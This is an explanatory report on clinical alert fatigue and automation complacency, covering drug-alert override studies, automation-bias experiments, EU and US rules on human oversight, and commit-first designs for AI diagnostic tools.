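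Drug allergy alerts show how false alarms arise. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) report in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* that software often warns about a whole class of related drugs when the risk of a reaction is small. Allergy records are also unreliable, partly because staff enter ordinary side effects as allergies. They cite a study of patients whose skin tests had found no penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, staff had wrongly recorded 20 as allergic again. Each entry could set off a false alarm the next time a doctor ordered penicillin.

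### How many overrides are appropriate?

Because so many alerts are false alarms, clinicians ought to override a large share of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In the studies that assessed the overrides, reviewers such as pharmacists and physicians judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

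| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The studies covered different hospitals and alerts, and each research team developed its own criteria for an appropriate override. Careless reviewing is unlikely to explain the wide ranges, because reviewers within each study usually agreed closely.

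An override can be wrong even when the clinician gives a sensible reason. The most common reasons in the studies were that the clinician would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. These reasons may be true, but a clinician can pick them from a menu without reading the alert. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. On the wards, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered.

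Inappropriate overrides can put patients in danger. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Many unimportant warnings had already been screened out, and clinicians accepted 40% of the remaining alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate, but others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the 68.2% figure may not apply to their colleagues.

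Neither figure proves that clinicians are reading the alerts. In the earlier example, the clinician who read nothing would have an override rate of 100%, with 92% of the overrides appropriate. A careful clinician who overrode only the 99 false alarms would have a similar override rate, 92%, but would have stopped the nine dangerous orders.

A system of alerts may still be useful even if clinicians override a high proportion of them. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for AHRQ, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with these alerts reduce medication errors, and weaker evidence that they prevent harm. But studies generally measured benefits and unintended effects separately, so the review could not estimate the net benefit.

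### Measuring fatigue

Researchers often treat the number of alerts or the override rate as if it measured fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a better measure. Only one review gave an operational measure of fatigue, and it was the number of alerts. The reviews reported 18 different metrics. Twelve reviews counted alerts and ten gave override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

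These metrics can point to different causes. Ray and colleagues discuss a study of outpatient alerts in which override rates varied considerably by alert type. Drug interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides, but not the highest override rate. If fatigue had made clinicians dismiss every alert, the rates should have been similar across types. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case stating the risk more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

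If a hospital's clinicians report little alert fatigue, they may have stopped paying attention to the alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts. One explained that staff did not rely on the alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved".

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from a baseline, after allowing for other influences. This is better than an override rate, which would count a clinician who correctly dismisses false alarms as fatigued. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure. It also requires a baseline from before the fatigue began, which may not exist where clinicians have seen thousands of alerts a year for a decade. And if a system overloaded its users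 from the first day, their responses could be poor from the start and never decline.

### Remedies and their results

Removing useless alerts is the most obvious remedy. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. If they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode, they would now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Removing those alerts would still save time.

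A narrowly targeted alert that keeps its effect would be better evidence. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant trend. Acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. The study shows that an alert can keep working for years, but not that its narrow target was the reason.

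Tiering reserves the most disruptive alerts for the most serious risks. Murad and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians heeded drug interaction alerts more often when the stated risk was higher. In their own data, the odds of a response rose by about 5% for each point on the patient's depression score, which the alert displayed. Clinicians seem willing to accept interruptions for serious risks. One clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that false positives were "tolerable" for more serious problems.

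Tiering can also improve the predictive value, but clinicians are then warned about fewer dangerous orders. Suppose a hospital can identify 100 of the 1,000 orders in the earlier example as high-risk, and that these include eight of the 10 dangerous ones. If the alert were limited to those 100 orders, clinicians would see about 16 alerts instead of 108, and 44% would be correct. They would be warned about roughly seven dangerous orders instead of nine. Tiering would still be worthwhile if clinicians read the 16 alerts but had been dismissing most of the 108.

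Another option is to send some alerts to pharmacists instead of doctors. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, concluded from a systematic review that tailoring alerts to clinical roles may help. Ray and colleagues gave that review their lowest quality rating. The 93% override rate at the children's hospital suggests that pharmacists also become fatigued. Redirecting an alert gives it to someone who knows more about drugs, but doesn't make the alert more likely to be correct.

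Varying an alert's appearance has the strongest experimental support as a remedy for desensitisation. In the app experiment, students refused 76% of dangerous apps when the alert's appearance varied and 55% when it did not. However, they were not clinicians, and the experiment lasted only three weeks. A new colour or animation also would not correct a low predictive value. Clinicians might look at the alerts for longer and find that 92 out of 100 did not need the extra attention.

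### Confirmations on AI suggestions

A fatigued clinician tends to take the quickest way past a prompt. For a drug alert, that usually means overriding the software's advice, but for a required confirmation of an AI diagnosis, it usually means accepting the suggestion. The same inattention would then look like underreliance in the drug alert records and overreliance in the AI tool's records.

If the box appears with every suggestion, the share of boxes that matter equals the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, 50 of every 1,000 boxes accompany a wrong suggestion. Reducing the error rate to 1% makes patients safer overall, but then only 10 in 1,000 boxes matter and doctors have even less reason to read them. Doctors are also likely to carry over the habit of dismissing boxes in the hospital's other software, particularly if this one looks similar.

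A hospital could have the doctor enter a diagnosis first and show the box, asking them to reconsider, only if the AI's diagnosis differs. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the doctor is wrong 100 times and the AI 50 times, including 20 cases in which both give the same wrong answer. If, for simplicity, one of them is always right when they disagree, the box appears 110 times, 80 because the doctor is wrong and 30 because the AI is. Every box then involves a real error, but the doctor still has to work out whose it is. No box appears in the 20 cases where both make the same mistake.

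This trigger also depends on doctors entering their own diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion. If they see the suggestion first, those who rely on the AI too much will agree with it and never see the box, even though they need it most.

The hospital could instead reserve the box for high-risk cases, much as AI Consult, a tool for clinics in Kenya, uses thresholds to decide when a clinician must stop. But high-risk cases are hard to define. If the box appears whenever the AI suggests cancer, it will make doctors check for false alarms but will not appear when the AI mistakes a tumour for an old scar. A trigger based on the patient's age and smoking history could catch some of those missed tumours because it would not depend on the AI's answer. It would also interrupt doctors for many older smokers without cancer, bringing back the low predictive value the hospital was trying to avoid.

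## How automation complacency weakens a required step

A doctor reading chest X-rays with an AI tool has to decide, often without noticing, how closely to check each suggestion. A close check takes time from the next patient, and if the tool is nearly always right, the check rarely changes anything. Doctors therefore tend to check less, which is called automation complacency. Psychologists mostly attribute it to how people divide their attention, not to laziness. People give less attention to a system that usually works, especially when they are handling other tasks at the same time.

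A required step is meant to make doctors pay some attention to every case. But software can only make them complete the step, and a doctor who has become complacent because the tool has a good record may do that without looking properly at the patient's image.

### Watching a system that usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

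After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing an automated routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

A trial in which doctors only examine AI suggestions in a quiet room may therefore overestimate how well they check in a busy emergency department. The experiment also suggests that complacency does not require an excellent tool, because some people in the constant condition had an unreliable one. Consistent performance may be enough for people to settle into one level of checking.

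Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and argued that complacency and automation bias both depend on where people direct their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for evidence oneself. They concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices. Practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias.

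People can reasonably check a reliable system less, since their attention could do more good elsewhere. To show that people check too little, an experiment needs a case where a quick check would have settled the matter.

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who designed experiments of this kind, distinguish two errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a doctor misses a tumour that the AI failed to mark. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a doctor records cancer because the AI marked an old scar.

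A confirmation box attached to each AI suggestion can prevent only commission errors, because no box appears when the AI overlooks a tumour.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and the correct response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a glance at these was enough to check the aid.

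| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid made students better overall and much worse when it failed. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. (The report's discussion puts accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, but its own average implies 59%.)

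On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, although they answered that question afterwards and may have been describing what they had already done.

### A second person, a prompt and accountability

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The second member of each pair had to help monitor the screen while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. The experimenters also gave three kinds of training. They told some crews that they could verify the instructions and others that they must. They told a third group that it must verify, and also taught it about omission and commission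 errors and how to avoid them.

Neither the second person nor the prompt significantly affected either kind of error. Crews who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for crews ordered to verify and 3.84 for crews who knew only that they could. The training made no significant difference to omission errors, perhaps because a missing instruction doesn't remind people of what they learned the way a wrong one does.

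The "Verify" prompt resembles a confirmation box, but it was weaker than a forcing function because the crew did not have to respond to it. It also appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so it did not help the crew decide which ones to check. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a reminder, but it does not show that a step requiring a gauge reading would fail.

Students working for course credit may not behave like professionals, but Skitka reports that automation bias also appeared in two-person crews of pilots in a NASA simulator. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

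Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested whether it would help to make pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits accountable for their performance. Accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only by searching the results afterwards, and it may be that careful people both check more and feel more responsible. A hospital that makes doctors sign for each AI suggestion would be imposing accountability, as the experimenters did without significant effect.

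Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Asking doctors afterwards whether they looked at the image is therefore a poor substitute for recording what they did.

### Electrocardiograms: complacency or lack of skill?

Clinicians have worked with automated diagnoses for decades. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and many ECG machines print an automated interpretation with the trace. One common finding is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

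*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary care patients in one Swedish region whom ECG machines had diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm. The machines were wrong in 89 cases (9%). Physicians did not correct 36 of these errors (40%), and 12 patients received anticoagulants they did not need. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) summarises another study, in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong machine diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

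These figures come from real patients, but they don't show that complacency caused the errors. Some of the physicians may have studied the trace carefully and still missed the mistake. NEJM Journal Watch reports a systematic review of 78 studies in which average accuracy at reading ECGs was 42% among medical students, 56% among residents, 69% among practising physicians and 75% among cardiologists and cardiology trainees. It may be sensible for a resident to defer to a machine that is right about atrial fibrillation 91% of the time, even if it is wrong about a particular patient.

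Complacency and lack of skill need different remedies. A forced pause might help a physician who could have spotted the error but didn't look, but it would do little for one who can't read the trace and needs training or a colleague's help. The Swedish researchers could not tell complacency from lack of skill because they worked from patient records, which don't include any reading the physician made before seeing the machine's answer.

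### Prescribing: when students obeyed false alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had a better comparison, because their participants also worked without automated advice. They asked 120 medical students in the final two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each list of medicines contained one that would endanger the patient. In three cases, an alert correctly identified it. In three others, the software missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one. The remaining three cases had no alerts.

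The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always double-check them in a drug reference built into the software. When an alert appeared, a student had to remove the medicine or type a reason for keeping it.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
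| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed more dangerous medicines with wrong alerts than with no alerts, even though they could look up every medicine in both cases. The study's design may explain part of the increase. Every list contained exactly one dangerous medicine, so a student who removed the medicine named in a false alert may have thought the search was over. In a hospital, however, a patient can have several problems or none.

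Only students who rejected an alert had to give a reason, so obeying was quicker, as it is in many hospital systems. Many who overrode false alerts wrote that the reference listed no such danger, which suggests that they had checked. Those who overrode correct alerts often just named the condition they were treating, such as "vomiting". Students who obeyed false alerts left no comparable record of why they trusted them.

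The experiment also challenges the view that complacency arises only when people divide their attention between tasks. The students had one task at a time, apart from occasional interruptions, and neither interruptions nor longer cases significantly changed automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the effort of verifying advice may matter too. People in the flight simulator could check a gauge by looking at it, whereas the students had to find the medicine in a reference, read the entry and apply it to the patient. An AI diagnosis may take even more effort to verify, so doctors could neglect the check even when they have nothing else to do.

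Strong automation bias does not mean that patients would be better off without the software. If *w* is the share of dangerous medicines that the alerts miss, the students' results imply that the share reaching the patient would be:

*8.3% × (1 − w) + 77.8% × w*

If the alerts miss one dangerous medicine in 10, students using them would miss about 15% of dangerous medicines, far below the 49% they missed unaided. The alerts would have to miss about 59% of dangerous medicines before they did more harm than good on this measure. The calculation assumes that students behave the same way however often the alerts fail, and it leaves out the harm to patients who lose safe medicines because of false alerts.

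### Does experience protect clinicians?

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings and made some wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
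|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little difference between a beginner and an expert. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the experts gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The results are still relevant because the AI was fictitious and the study tested how radiologists respond to a wrong answer they attribute to a machine. A current tool would make fewer errors, though they might be more convincing.

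Beginners may defer to a wrong AI suggestion because they can't see the error, or because they notice something odd but doubt themselves. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* suggests that medical students and residents are especially prone to automation bias because they lack experience or confidence, and cites studies in which people with more experience of a task valued an algorithm's advice less.

Seniority creates a similar pressure. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue that overruling a trusted AI system may feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who uses an AI system for chest pain, as the department's guideline requires. She believes it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% probability to one diagnosis, which fits the symptoms,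 so she starts treatment, but the patient has a rarer condition that makes the treatment dangerous.

The junior doctor in this example might be wrong even if the AI's probabilities were accurate, because 24 of every 100 such patients would have something else. Having her tick a box to show whether she agrees with the diagnosis would not alert her to this risk, but asking her which of the less likely conditions would make the treatment dangerous would at least direct her attention to the 24%.

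### Losing the skill to check

A required check is worth little if the person doing it has lost the skill to do it well, and regular use of automation might cause that loss. This concern predates medical AI. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported on research indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the thinking skills they need in unexpected situations.

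A 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides more direct evidence about doctors. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the procedure. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

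The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The study also cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a change of habit. Doctors who are used to seeing the growths marked may search the screen less actively but still recognise a growth when they look at it. A change of habit might be easier to reverse, for instance with regular sessions without the AI.

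If the effect is real, it also makes the mammography results less reassuring. The very experienced radiologists did best when the suggestions were wrong, but they probably gained most of their experience reading images unaided. Doctors who train with AI from the start may not become as good at catching its errors, even after as many years in the job.

### Why a better tool is harder to check

Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so reducing a tool's errors can leave clinicians less able to detect the ones that remain. Careful checking also turns up an error less often. With a tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time, a doctor who sees 20 suggestions a day encounters one error about every 50 working days, and may never learn that it was an error.

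The invented figures below illustrate what this could do to patients.

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors that doctors accept | Wrong suggestions accepted per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30 |
| 2% | 30% | 6 |
| 2% | 80% | 16 |

If doctors kept checking as carefully as before, the better tool would reduce the number of accepted errors from 30 to 6. If they became complacent, the number would fall only to 16. Patients would still be safer than with the old tool but would lose much of the possible improvement.

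The check also takes more time for each error it catches. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 checks take a little over eight hours. They catch 70 errors in the first row, or one every seven minutes, but only four in the last row, or one every two hours. Doctors also reject some correct suggestions. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the 980 correct ones in the last row, they would introduce about 10 errors while catching four. The required check would then make diagnosis less accurate overall, though it could still be worthwhile if the four errors were much more dangerous than the 10.

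### One click, two causes

Clinicians become complacent when advice is mostly right, and then accept it without verifying it. Alert fatigue has the opposite origin. It develops when prompts are mostly useless, and it leads clinicians to dismiss them without considering them. The students who obeyed 64% of false alerts had seen only a few alerts, from a system they had heard was highly accurate. Hospital doctors who override more than 90% of alerts have seen thousands, mostly false.

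The same AI tool can cause both problems. If its designers set it to mark every faint shadow, most marks will be false alarms and doctors will learn to dismiss them. If they set it to mark only the clearest tumours, doctors will have good reason to believe each mark, but the tool will miss more tumours. Doctors who have come to trust it may take an unmarked image to be normal.

A quick click on "confirm" could come from complacency or fatigue. A complacent doctor reads the words "lung cancer", trusts the tool and clicks. A fatigued doctor clicks before reading anything, as with every other box that day. The log records both clicks the same way, but the remedies differ. Showing fewer boxes might help the fatigued doctor, who would have more reason to read those that remained. It would not help the complacent doctor, who already reads the box and would still not check the image.

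A hospital could distinguish complacent doctors from fatigued ones with an absurd test suggestion, such as a broken wrist on a chest X-ray. A complacent doctor would probably notice the error because they read the suggestion, while a fatigued doctor would probably confirm it. A plausible but wrong suggestion would probably get past both.

### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias". Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) write in *The EU AI Act* that most clinical AI tools count as high-risk. Article 26 requires hospitals to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and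 to support them.

Skitka taught the third group of crews something close to awareness of automation bias. That training reduced commission errors by about a third compared with crews who knew only that they could verify, but it did not reduce omission errors. A hospital could therefore meet Article 14's awareness requirement and still have doctors who miss whatever the AI misses. Article 14 also does not prescribe a particular forcing function, such as a confirmation box or a commit-first step.

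The start date for these duties is not entirely clear. Dennstädt and colleagues write that the rules for high-risk systems become fully enforceable in August 2026, but the original Act set August 2027 for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these products until as late as August 2028. Many hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU survey felt ready.

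European data protection law offers a stricter idea of a human check. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone who can change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A doctor who clicks "confirm" without opening the X-ray would not meet that description, although the log would record a human's approval of the diagnosis.

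A 2016 US statute exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, such as the chest X-ray tool, but could cover software that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's written symptoms and history.

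In 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and when a clinician must act urgently. Its January 2026 revision is more permissive toward software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

The US test concerns only whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation. The students in the prescribing experiment could have checked every alert against the drug reference, and the researchers had told them to, but the students followed most of the false alerts.

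## Asking for the clinician's diagnosis before showing the AI's

A commit-first step hides an AI tool's diagnosis until doctors have recorded their own. Doctors who see the AI's diagnosis straight away can choose whether to check it, and this step removes that choice.

With the chest X-ray tool, the software would save and lock the doctor's first diagnosis, show the AI's suggestion, and then save the doctor's final answer.

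Asking doctors for their diagnosis first could improve the final diagnosis in two ways. They have to search the whole image, because no mark from the AI draws their eye to one part of it. They also find out when they disagree with the tool, which gives them a reason to look again.

### Other ways to delay or limit the AI's advice

Researchers have tried several other designs meant to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These designs differ in how much evidence they leave of what the person thought.

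| Design | What the doctor experiences | What the software can record about the doctor's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Commit-first step | Enters a diagnosis, then sees the AI's | The first diagnosis |
| Forced wait | Sees the case for a fixed time before the AI's answer appears | Nothing |
| Advice on request | Sees the AI's answer only after clicking a button | Whether and when the doctor asked |
| Partial explanation | Sees the AI's answer with only part of the reasoning | Nothing |
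| Competing diagnoses | Sees two diagnoses, each with arguments for it | Which one the doctor chose |

A forced wait gives people time to form their own answer, but they may not use it that way. Giving advice only on request is meant to reduce the resistance people may feel when advice they did not ask for contradicts them. It is barely a forcing function, since a doctor can finish the case without asking for the advice. Partial explanations leave gaps that people have to fill themselves.

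### An experiment with photographs of meals

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared having people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, making them wait 30 seconds for it, and showing it only on request. They used nutrition instead of medicine because they wanted a task that ordinary people could do. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about 10.

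A simulated AI suggested ingredient replacements and explained them by giving the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it was designed to miss the main source of carbohydrates and suggest replacing an ingredient that contained few.

The analysis covered 199 US adults recruited online. Each answered questions under two designs. The designs included one with no AI, ordinary displays that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with its stated confidence, and three forcing designs.

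| | No AI | Ordinary display | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both ingredients right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

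When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the right ingredient was 41 percentage points lower with the ordinary display than with no AI. The forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. Overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people followed, fell from 64% to 48%. Across all the questions, people did about equally well with the forcing designs and the ordinary display.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the result supports them as a group but doesn't establish that writing down an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds. A hospital that only wanted to prevent errors might reasonably choose whichever design its doctors found least annoying. If it also wanted to know how they used the tool, it would need them to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because a wait leaves no record of what the doctor thought.

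Buçinca and colleagues report that people performed best with the designs they liked least. The evidence is mostly correlational. People who gave their design higher ratings for trust and preference got fewer answers right when the AI was wrong. This could happen even if the design had no effect, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its wrong answers. The average preference rating was 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the ordinary display, a difference that was not statistically significant, but participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

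The researchers also asked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. They split the participants at the median score. When the AI was wrong, the upper half improved from 2% to 11% at getting both ingredients right, and the lower half improved from 3% to 6%. Only the upper half's improvement was significant. But at choosing the ingredient to remove, the upper half improved by 21 points and the lower half by 17, and both improvements were significant. The evidence that forcing helps the lower half less is therefore fairly weak.

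Doctors might respond differently from these participants, who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work and harmed nobody if they chose the wrong ingredient. The participants also had a good chance of spotting the AI's errors, because the food it had missed was visible on the plate. A scar that looks like a tumour is much harder to recognise, even for a doctor who has stopped to think.

### When forcing costs more than it gains

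Forcing did not raise overall accuracy in the meal experiment, apparently because people who question an AI's wrong answers also question some of its right ones. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *g* be the accuracy gained when the AI is wrong, and *l* the accuracy lost when it is right, both in percentage points. Then:

*net gain = (1 − p) × g − p × l*

The gain and loss balance when *p* = *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*). If the AI is right more often than that, the step lowers overall accuracy.

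For the choice of ingredient to remove, *g* was 19 points. Buçinca and colleagues do not give accuracy for the questions that the AI got right, but their other figures imply it. With the ordinary display, people were right on 56% of all questions and on 8% of the quarter that the AI got wrong, so they were right on about 72% of the rest (0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 72 = 56). The same calculation gives 67% for the forcing designs, so *l* was about 5 points. The break-even accuracy is 19 ÷ (19 + 5), or about 0.79.

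| AI accuracy (*p*) | Gained when the AI is wrong | Lost when the AI is right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.6 points | 3.0 points | +4.6 points |
| 75% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points | +1.0 point |
| 79% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 0 |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 4.5 points | −2.6 points |
| 95% | 1.0 point | 4.8 points | −3.8 points |

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any clinical tool. The one-point difference in overall accuracy could easily be chance, and rounding in the published figures alone could put the break-even point anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.84. On the stricter measure, which requires getting both ingredients right, forcing raised accuracy by 6 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. The break-even point is then about 0.56, well below the AI's actual accuracy of 0.75.

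The table also assumes that *g* and *l* stay the same as the AI improves, which is probably wrong. Doctors check a reliable tool less, so a forced step would have more overreliance to correct, and *g* might rise. But doctors who expect the tool to be right may type their first diagnosis carelessly, which would lower *g*.

A hospital would also have to decide how much each kind of error matters. If accepting a wrong suggestion does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even accuracy rises to 0.95, because the 19 points are multiplied by five (95 ÷ 100). If rejecting a right suggestion is five times worse, as it might be when the AI has found a treatable cancer, the break-even accuracy falls to 0.43.

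Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose an AI tool is correct on 98% of clear X-rays but only 60% of those with a faint shadow. With the meal experiment's figures, the formula predicts that a commit-first step would lower accuracy by about 4.5 points on the clear images and raise it by 4.6 points on the others. The hospital would need to know in advance which images the tool is likely to get wrong, and the plan would fail if the tool were confident in its wrong answers.

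### Doctors who answered before or after the AI

Asking for a diagnosis first had the same mix of benefits and drawbacks among radiologists. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to register a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful.

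When these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. This side effect is worrying because disagreement is the best sign the step provides that the radiologist or the AI has made a mistake. A hospital could automatically send some of these cases to a second reader, though this would take up that reader's time.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the largest physician trial in this section to test the order in which the clinician and the AI give their diagnoses. The 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders who did not know how each physician had worked marked the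 answers on a 19-point scale.

The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working alongside a clinician. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case and saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare the physician's analysis with its own.

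| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician-first group, before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Clinician-first group, after seeing it | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These scores are shares of the available marks, so a score of 85% does not mean that physicians diagnosed 85% of the patients correctly. Both groups scored significantly higher with the AI than the clinician-first group had without it. The three-point difference between the two workflows was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of clinician-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

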